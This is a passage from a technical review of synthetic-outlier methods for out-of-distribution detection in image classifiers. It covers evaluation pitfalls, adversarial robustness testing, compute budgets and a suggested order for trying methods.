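The angle to the nearest class isn't a reliable substitute for a detection test either. For SSD+, unfamiliar images are on average only about five degrees farther from a prototype than known images, compared with twelve degrees for PALM, but SSD+ has a much better FPR95. A gap of five degrees can be enough when the angles vary little, and the averages don't show that variation. SSD+ also uses a score that accounts for the variation in each direction. Similarly, house numbers lie farther from the known classes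 with HamOS than with NPOS (92.2° against 85.7°), but NPOS detects them slightly better.

These angles also leave most questions about representation quality unanswered. Li and Zhang measured them in a small extra part of the network that a contrastive loss trains to arrange the classes on a sphere. The classification layer uses the features that feed into this part, which may have changed much less. The OOD images came from the same five far-OOD sets as in the detection test, so the angles provide no evidence about near-OOD images.

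A linear probe on a different task would be a better test of general feature quality. For instance, a network trained to recognise cars and trucks could have learned only that animals are unfamiliar. That would be fine for detection, but its features would be of little use for classifying the animals later.

### Kinds of outlier missing from training

The most revealing test uses kinds of outlier that did not appear in training. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers with the uniform loss on real outliers. One learned the CIFAR-10 classes with house numbers from SVHN as outliers, and the other swapped the two datasets. The table gives the share of OOD images that each classifier rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images, so higher is better.

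| Known classes | OOD images | Outliers in training? | Ordinary training | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Yes | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | No | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | No | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | No | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | No | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN scenes | No | 46.3% | 100.0% |
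| SVHN | Gaussian noise | No | 56.1% | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to detect house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at detecting other photographs. If the test had included only house numbers, the method would have looked like a complete success. Classification accuracy did not show the decline either, since it rose from 80.14% to 80.56%.

When a house-number classifier was trained with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers instead, the benefit carried over to every other kind of image. House numbers all look fairly similar, so a network can reject them with a simple rule, such as rejecting anything with a large digit in the middle, which doesn't help with photographs of scenes. CIFAR-10 images are more varied, so the easiest way for a house-number classifier to reject them is to learn what house numbers look like and treat everything else as unfamiliar.

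Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure, that house numbers don't cover the other kinds of OOD images well enough. Their GAN was meant to solve this problem, and it did improve detection of the LSUN scenes. They also emphasise that it beat training on real outliers, but the real outliers in that comparison were the house numbers, which had made detection of these scenes worse.

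They also tried an ordinary GAN that only imitates the training images. Its images often improved detection, but the special GAN did better in every case. This comparison is a useful control for any sampler. If crude outliers give most of the benefit, careful placement can't be the main reason for the improvement.

### Noise patterns and traces of the generator

Synthetic outliers can contain cues that real unfamiliar inputs lack, such as the noise pattern that the classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues memorised. Training with one kind of noise and testing with another, for instance with larger grains or different colours, can reveal this problem. If FPR95 is near zero on the first kind but no better than before training on the second, the network has memorised the pattern.

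Image generators can leave subtler traces, such as unusually smooth surfaces. As with machine-written text, the control is to create images of the known classes with the same generator. If the detector rejects generated images of a known class, such as cars, about as often as generated outliers, it has probably learned to recognise the generator.

Du, Sun and colleagues had already generated suitable images for this control as extra training pictures of known classes. If the ID training data also includes such pictures, the generator's traces no longer separate ID images from outliers, so the network is less likely to rely on them. The test then also needs photographs of unfamiliar objects, since generated outliers alone can't show whether the detector works on real pictures.

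Synthetic feature vectors can also contain traces of how they were generated, such as the negative numbers that a Gaussian sampler produces and a ReLU does not. A quick test is to set these numbers to zero and compute the outlier loss again. A sharp rise in the loss would mean that the network had partly learned to detect negative numbers.

### Outliers inside the known classes

The opposite problem is an outlier that looks like a known class. Lee and colleagues found that their GAN for handwritten digits still produced some images that resembled digits. Training on these as outliers would make the classifier less confident on real digits.

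Li and Zhang illustrate the problem for feature vectors with two-dimensional maps of CIFAR-10. Some VOS outliers lie inside the clusters of known classes and many NPOS outliers lie close together, while HamOS outliers cover more of the space between clusters. But VOS looks different in Karzanov and Detyniecki's map, and two-dimensional maps are only a rough guide, so these maps don't show how common the problem is.

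It is better to measure it in the original feature space. One way is to proceed as follows:

1. Compute the distance from each held-out ID image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images.
2. Find the distance that 95% of these ID images do not exceed.
3. Count how many synthetic outliers have a smaller distance than that.

If 40% of the outliers fall below the limit, a large part of the outlier loss acts on vectors that look ordinary by this measure. These vectors may still lie outside the known classes, because the distance might miss a difference that matters. But the count can reveal that the sampler has stopped working during training, and repeating it every few epochs takes little compute.

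For images and text, people should look at a random sample of the synthetic outliers. They should look most closely at the outliers with the lowest OOD scores, which are either the most useful ones or mislabelled examples of a known class. If the classifier accepts fewer and fewer held-out ID images at a fixed threshold while the outlier loss falls, the outliers probably overlap with the known classes.

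### Errors in the test data

A test set can also contain in-distribution images wrongly labelled as outliers. Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 such Tiny ImageNet images from their CIFAR-10 test. If these images are left in, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score.

Suppose those images had remained in a test set of 10,000, so that 12% of the supposed OOD images were really ID. A detector that perfectly separated known from unknown classes would still accept 95% of the mislabelled images, giving an FPR95 of about 11.4%. Its AUROC would be about 94%, because it would rank the mislabelled images no higher than other ID images. A detector with an FPR95 of 5% on this test would reject many images that it should accept.

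Mislabelled images matter most when a detector is good, because most of its remaining errors may come from wrong labels. Looking through the OOD images with the lowest scores is a quick way to find mislabelled ones. The reviewer should not know which method produced the scores, because they might otherwise be tempted to remove only the images that make their own method look bad.

A test with correct labels can still measure the wrong thing. For instance, a good result in the coloured-digit test for GCOS is little evidence of whether the network would detect a letter.

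### Tuning on the test data

A method can also look better than it is because its settings were chosen to suit the test. Lee and colleagues tuned their method on images from each OOD dataset and report only the best test result for each method. Their candidate values for the outlier weight, batch size and learning rate allow 126 combinations.

Picking the best of many results makes a method look better than it is. If all 126 combinations were equally good and each result had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best result would be about 2.6 points better than the true value. Methods with more settings can benefit more from this. HamOS has at least seven settings for its sampler and loss, while maximum softmax probability has none.

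Tuning on the test distribution also gives the method information it wouldn't have in use. A small weight may be best for detecting textures and a large one for detecting scenes, but the user of a road-scene model doesn't know whether the next unfamiliar object will be a moose or a fallen tree. And tuning on one distribution doesn't guarantee good results on others. The weights that Lee and colleagues tried included zero, which is ordinary training, so a search on Tiny ImageNet could have avoided the decline there. They had probably used images of house numbers to choose the settings for that test.

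The remedy is to choose the settings on other outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues and VOS did, and to use the final test sets only once. The choice of validation outliers still matters, because settings that work well for noisy photographs may not be the best for unknown objects. Every method in a comparison should get a similar number of tuning attempts.

### Adversarially altered inputs

None of the tests above use inputs altered to fool the detector. An attacker can raise or lower the OOD score with changes too small for people to notice. A picture of a moose could then pass as a car, or the detector could reject an ordinary stop sign.

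Such attacks work because many tiny changes can add up. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the attacker can change each of them by up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the OOD score changes by 0.01 per unit change in any one number. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total effect is 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01, or almost 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by less than 0.02. Good results on noisy images are therefore no evidence that a detector can withstand an attack.

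The attacker finds the right changes by computing the gradient of the OOD score with respect to the pixels. In a common attack, the attacker takes a small step along the gradient, brings every pixel back within the allowed range, and repeats this many times. A proper test includes attacks on both OOD images, to make them look familiar, and ID images, to make them look unfamiliar.

Training on synthetic feature vectors alone offers little protection against an attacker. It can improve the boundary around a class in feature space, but an attacker who changes the pixels of an outlier, such as a moose, may be able to move its features far inside that boundary. The earlier layers also have to become less sensitive to small changes in the image, and ordinary outlier training isn't designed to do this.

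The usual defence is adversarial training, which finds the most harmful small change to every training example at each step and trains the network on the altered version. For a detector, the altered examples have to include outliers as well as ID images. Hein and colleagues did something similar with their noise images.

*RODEO* combines adversarial training with generated images. The images must be varied and close to the known classes, or the network may become robust only around a few easy examples. AROS, a method from 2025, works with feature vectors instead. It samples outliers from regions where the known classes have low density, much like VOS, and adds a component meant to pull slightly disturbed features back to a stable position. In the reported results, both methods detect outliers under attack much better than detectors without such a defence.

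Those results hold only for the kinds and sizes of change that the researchers tested. The attacker should also know the complete detector, including its score and any added component, because an attack on the classifier alone may leave the OOD score almost unchanged. Making a detector robust usually worsens its performance on unaltered images, so researchers should report results on those images alongside results under attack.

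A failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is robust, since some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker. One can check for this by gradually allowing larger changes to the image. With no limit, the attacker could replace the outlier with an in-distribution image, so detection has to fail at some point. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak. Other useful checks are attacks that need no gradient and altered images created using a different network.

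## What synthesis costs and how to choose a method

The compute needed to make synthetic outliers depends largely on how often a method has to make them. An image generator can produce all its outliers before training starts, but a feature sampler has to keep producing new ones because the features change whenever the network does.

Producing the outliers accounts for only part of the computation and storage a method needs. Some methods first train an encoder or a generator. Outlier images also pass through the whole network in every epoch, while outlier features pass only through the last layer. Stored images need disk space, and queues of features need memory. Tuning repeats much of the computation for every setting.

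### Reported training times

Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, timed several methods on CIFAR-100 with one V100, a 2017 GPU. Their method, outlier-aware learning (OAL), runs Stable Diffusion but skips its last step, which turns a compressed internal representation into an image. OAL trains on 300 of these representations instead of 100,000 images. *BOOD* gives times for two methods that generate full images, but doesn't name the GPU.

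| Method | Training an encoder | Making outliers | Training the classifier | Total | Source and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | – | – | 2.4 h | 2.4 h | Gao and colleagues, one V100 |
| VOS | – | during training | 12.6 h | 12.6 h | Gao and colleagues, one V100 |
| OAL | – | 0.5 h | 8.7 h | 9.2 h | Gao and colleagues, one V100 |
| Dream-OOD | 8.2 h | 10.1 h | 8.5 h | 26.8 h | Copied by Gao and colleagues from its original publication |
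| Dream-OOD | 0.61 h | 7.55 h | 8.5 h | 16.7 h | *BOOD*, GPU not named |
| BOOD | 0.62 h | 7.6 h | 8.5 h | 16.7 h | *BOOD*, GPU not named |

The two totals for Dream-OOD differ by ten hours, mainly because of the encoder. Different hardware or training lengths could explain the gap, so OAL's apparent saving of almost 18 hours over Dream-OOD is unreliable. The comparison between OAL and VOS is more reliable because both ran on the same GPU. OAL took 27% less time than VOS, but still almost four times as long as ordinary training.

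OAL saves time by using fewer outliers. It takes half an hour to generate 300, or six seconds each, compared with 0.27 seconds per image in *BOOD*. Skipping the final decoding step can't save much time, because the diffusion model still has to remove the noise step by step.

*GOOD* avoids the encoder and criticises earlier methods for the computing the encoder requires, but by the figures in *BOOD*, the encoder accounts for less than 4% of the total time. GOOD also adds a backward pass through the diffusion model at every denoising step, to compute how a change to the noisy image would affect an OOD score. It could still be faster overall than Dream-OOD because it needs fewer images (23,000 instead of 100,000).

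### A budget for images

At an assumed one second per image, generating 100,000 images would take about 28 GPU-hours. At the speed reported in *BOOD*, it would take 7.5 hours. The images in *BOOD* take up 11.7 GB, or about 117 kB each.

This time is spent only once. If ten training runs use the same images, each run's share of the 28 hours is 2.8 hours, even if the runs use different networks, losses or random seeds. However, the images remain suitable only while the list of known classes stays the same. If someone adds "moose" to a road-scene model's known classes, any outlier that shows a moose must be removed.

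Generation time and storage also grow with the number of classes. BOOD generates 1,000 images per class, so it would need a million images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Generating them would take 278 hours at one second per image, or 75 hours at the speed in *BOOD*, and storing them would take 117 GB. A smaller set may be enough, since a quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit in the street-scene experiment.

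Training on the images takes extra time in every run. If each batch contains as many outliers as ID images, the network processes twice as many images per step. *BOOD* doesn't report the training time for the same network without outliers, so we can't tell how much of its 8.5 hours was due to them.

### A budget for feature vectors

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports how long three samplers take to make the outliers for one training step. The last column is calculated from those times, assuming 20 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million images with 256 images per batch, or about 100,100 steps.

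| Sampler | CIFAR-10, per step | CIFAR-100, per step | ImageNet-1K, per step | ImageNet-1K, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 0.021 s | 0.233 s | 3.371 s | 94 h |
| NPOS | 0.027 s | 0.254 s | 4.695 s | 131 h |
| HamOS | 0.035 s | 0.287 s | 3.625 s | 101 h |

With 128 images per batch, 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would need less than five minutes of HamOS sampling. But the time grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of classes, and on ImageNet-1K it reaches about four days. Feature sampling therefore does not always take less time than image generation, and it must be repeated for every new training run.

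HamOS is about as fast as VOS only because it makes fewer outliers. Li and Zhang used 20 outliers per class for HamOS, 200 for VOS and 400 for NPOS. On ImageNet-1K, HamOS takes about 11 times as long as VOS to make each outlier. Their VOS settings also differ from the original ones, under which VOS drew 10,000 vectors per class and kept one.

With the original settings, a literal implementation would be very wasteful on ImageNet-1K. For 1,000 classes and 512 features, it would generate

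1,000 × 10,000 × 512 = 5.12 billion numbers

at every step. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they would fill 20.5 GB. Processing one class at a time would reduce this to about 20 MB, but the number of calculations would stay the same.

A shortcut avoids nearly all of these calculations. To draw from a Gaussian, a program draws a vector of independent noise, stretches it to match the covariance, and adds the class mean. The sample's Mahalanobis distance is the length of the noise vector. Because this length is independent of the vector's direction, the most extreme of 10,000 draws has a random direction and an unusually large length. The sampler can therefore draw one random direction per class and give it a length from the distribution of the largest of 10,000 such lengths. In 512 dimensions this length is always close to 25.3. The outliers have exactly the same distribution as before, but the sampler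 needs about 513,000 random numbers per step instead of 5.12 billion.

Of the remaining work, computing the covariance would take the most time. With queues of 1,000 vectors per class, the program would store a million vectors (about 2 GB), and recomputing the covariance from all of them at every step would be slow. Updating it every hundred steps would probably be enough late in training, when the features change slowly. The times in the table therefore depend on each sampler's implementation as well as on the method.

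Other samplers can save time by reusing outliers for several training steps. Keeping each batch for ten steps would reduce HamOS's 101 hours to about ten, though someone would have to test whether detection stays as good. Introducing outliers late in training, as Du and colleagues did, also saves time. Adding them only in the last third avoids two thirds of the sampling.

### Fixed images and fresh features

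A fixed set of synthetic images can become too easy during training. Once the network gives low confidence to all of them, they contribute little to the loss, even if it still gives high confidence to other unfamiliar objects. The network may also memorise the images after many epochs. A sampler that draws new feature vectors as the network changes can keep placing them near the current edge of each class.

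Freshly synthesized features are useful only to the network they were made for, and only at that point in training. Images can be reused in later runs after a person or a second model has filtered them once. A compromise is to generate a large set of images, remove any that show a known class, and regularly select those that are hardest for the current network. Each selection requires a forward pass over the candidates but no new images.

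### Tuning can cost more than generation

With image generators, some settings take longer to test than others. Changing the weight on BOOD's outlier loss requires only another 8.5 hours of training. Changing the number of steps across the class boundary also requires new images, so each value takes about 16 hours. Testing the six values from zero to five, as *BOOD* does, would take about 97 hours, almost six times the total in the table of training times. *BOOD* acknowledges that its settings may be difficult to tune and suggests that future work choose the number of steps automatically.

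GOOD reduces this problem by mixing images from 25 settings instead of choosing a single best one. Two numbers control how strongly it pushes an image away from the known classes, and it uses every combination of five values of each. The resulting outliers vary in difficulty.

HamOS is most sensitive to the weight on the outlier loss. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 10.48% with a weight of 0.1 and 17.38% with 0.5. Changing the number of neighbours, the rejection margin or the number of leapfrog steps raised FPR95 by at most about three points. Across these four settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the default value had the lowest FPR95 in all eight comparisons. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, so defaults fixed in advance should have lost some comparisons by chance. Li and Zhang may therefore have chosen the defaults using similar results, and a new user might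 need to repeat some of that tuning.

### What the extra computing buys

The most useful comparisons keep the data and network the same and give the method without outliers as much training. Li and Zhang made some comparisons like this. Besides fine-tuning for 20 epochs, they trained CIFAR networks from scratch for 100 and 500 epochs. The table gives average FPR95 on far-OOD images.

| Known classes | Epochs | CIDER, no outliers | VOS | NPOS | HamOS |
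|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 18.79% | 27.06% | 26.42% | 12.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 11.59% | 32.53% | 19.61% | 10.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.36% | 61.27% | 77.56% | 50.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 48.71% | 52.31% | 72.89% | 40.81% |

On CIFAR-10, training CIDER longer without outliers brought almost the same improvement as HamOS. After 500 epochs, the two methods were one point apart, which is less than the standard deviation for HamOS. CIDER was also more accurate on the known classes, at 95.43% against 93.83% for HamOS.

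HamOS had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. After 500 epochs, it beat CIDER by 7.9 points and PALM, the best method without outliers, by 4.8. Its average accuracy was 75.46%, but the reported standard deviation is 12.47 points, so either at least one run went badly wrong or the standard deviation is a misprint. VOS and NPOS did worse than CIDER in every row of the table, so adding outliers doesn't guarantee a benefit even with long training.

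Gao and colleagues' experiments show why such controls are necessary. OAL also uses distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger, already trained one. They tested OAL's parts separately on CIFAR-100, with six OOD datasets. All rows except the second use the energy score.

| Training and score | AUROC | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 80.85% | 76.22% | 2.4 h |
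| No outliers, nearest-neighbour score | 83.67% | 76.22% | 2.4 h |
| VOS | 78.64% | 74.04% | 12.6 h |
| OAL's outliers without distillation | 80.12% | 75.06% | not given |
| Distillation without outliers | 83.50% | 77.42% | not given |
| Complete OAL, mean of three runs | 83.36% | 76.89% | 9.2 h |

The outliers alone made both detection and accuracy slightly worse, while distillation alone did as well as the complete method. Gao and colleagues credit the generated outliers with an improvement, but they compare the best of three complete runs with a version that lacks the diffusion outliers, and the average of the three runs is worse than that version. Their result is therefore poor evidence that 300 outliers can replace 100,000, because the improvement may not come from outliers.

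Replacing the energy score with nearest-neighbour distance gave the same improvement without any new training. With OAL, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell slightly, from 83.67% to 83.39%. On CIFAR-10, OAL raised the AUROC of the energy score from 93.68% to 95.19%, but there is no distillation-only result for that dataset.

Image generation has a stronger result on ImageNet-100. In *GOOD*'s comparison, NCIS had an average FPR95 of 33.89%, about seven points lower than ReAct, the best post-hoc method, and ten points lower than NPOS. NCIS lowered accuracy by 0.4 points compared with the original network, and NPOS lowered it by 2.3. Many of these figures match those in earlier papers, so a new side-by-side run would be more convincing.

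GOOD reached 9.22% on photographs of plants, compared with 20.70% for NCIS. But it also uses a new score that combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance. The weight of each part depends on how the distances of the whole test set differ from those of ordinary ID images. The detector therefore needs a group of test inputs before it can score any of them, and access to that group is an advantage that the other methods didn't have. A road-scene model that has to assess one object at a time couldn't use the score in this form.

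None of these experiments compares HamOS with an image generator on the same data and network. There is also little evidence about feature quality. Li and Zhang measured the angles between known classes and unfamiliar images, but neither *BOOD* nor Gao and colleagues tested whether the trained features work better on another task. Someone who mainly wants better features therefore has little reason to generate these outliers. Synthetic negatives are a more direct option, although choosing a better queue length may help just as much.

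### Which method to try first

It makes sense to start with the method that needs the fewest resources and move to the next only if the results are not good enough. The methods below are ordered by the resources they need, which is not the same as ordering them by expected benefit, because on ImageNet-100 feature sampling did worse than post-hoc methods and image generation did better.

The first step is to try several post-hoc scores on the ordinary network, including energy, nearest-neighbour distance and a method that adjusts the activations, because the best score can differ between datasets. ASH, which removes small activations and rescales the rest, had an FPR95 of 54.22% on CIFAR-10, much worse than nearest-neighbour distance, but it was the best post-hoc score on ImageNet-1K. Post-hoc methods can still need memory. For example, storing a 2,048-feature vector for every ImageNet-1K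 training image takes about 10.5 GB.

If the best score still accepts too many near-OOD inputs, and no suitable collected outliers are available, feature sampling is the next method to try. It needs a control with the same loss, number of epochs and tuning effort, but with a weight of zero on the outliers. Each needs at least three runs to show how much the results vary. Sampling is worth keeping if it beats both the control and the best post-hoc score by clearly more than that variation, without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If the control does equally well, the improvement came from the better training, and the sampler can be removed.

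Image generation is worth considering when the network maps unfamiliar objects to the same region of feature space as known ones. One can check this by finding the training features nearest to the validation outliers that the detector accepts. If a moose's features are as close to those of the training horses as another horse's are, changing the last layer won't separate them, but training the earlier layers on generated images might. If the missed objects already lie in regions with few training features, a better score or sampler may be enough.

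A pilot can show whether a full set is worth generating. At one second each, 5,000 images take about 1.4 hours. The pilot can involve checking a sample by eye, training one model with 2,500 images and another with all 5,000, and testing both on real photographs. If the model trained with the larger set detects near-OOD objects clearly better, generating more images is reasonable. If neither model improves on the control, 100,000 similar images probably won't help. For subjects that the generator draws badly, such as medical scans, checking the sample may be enough to end the pilot.

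Stopping after the first step is often right. On ImageNet-1K, ASH had an FPR95 of 26.75% on the ordinary network, and the best result with HamOS, using the Scale score, was 25.55%. The difference of 1.2 points is about the same as the standard deviation of either result. Even if the difference is real, it would mean catching 12 more unfamiliar inputs out of a thousand in a million inputs. At the measured speed, sampling the outliers for the HamOS network would take about 100 hours.
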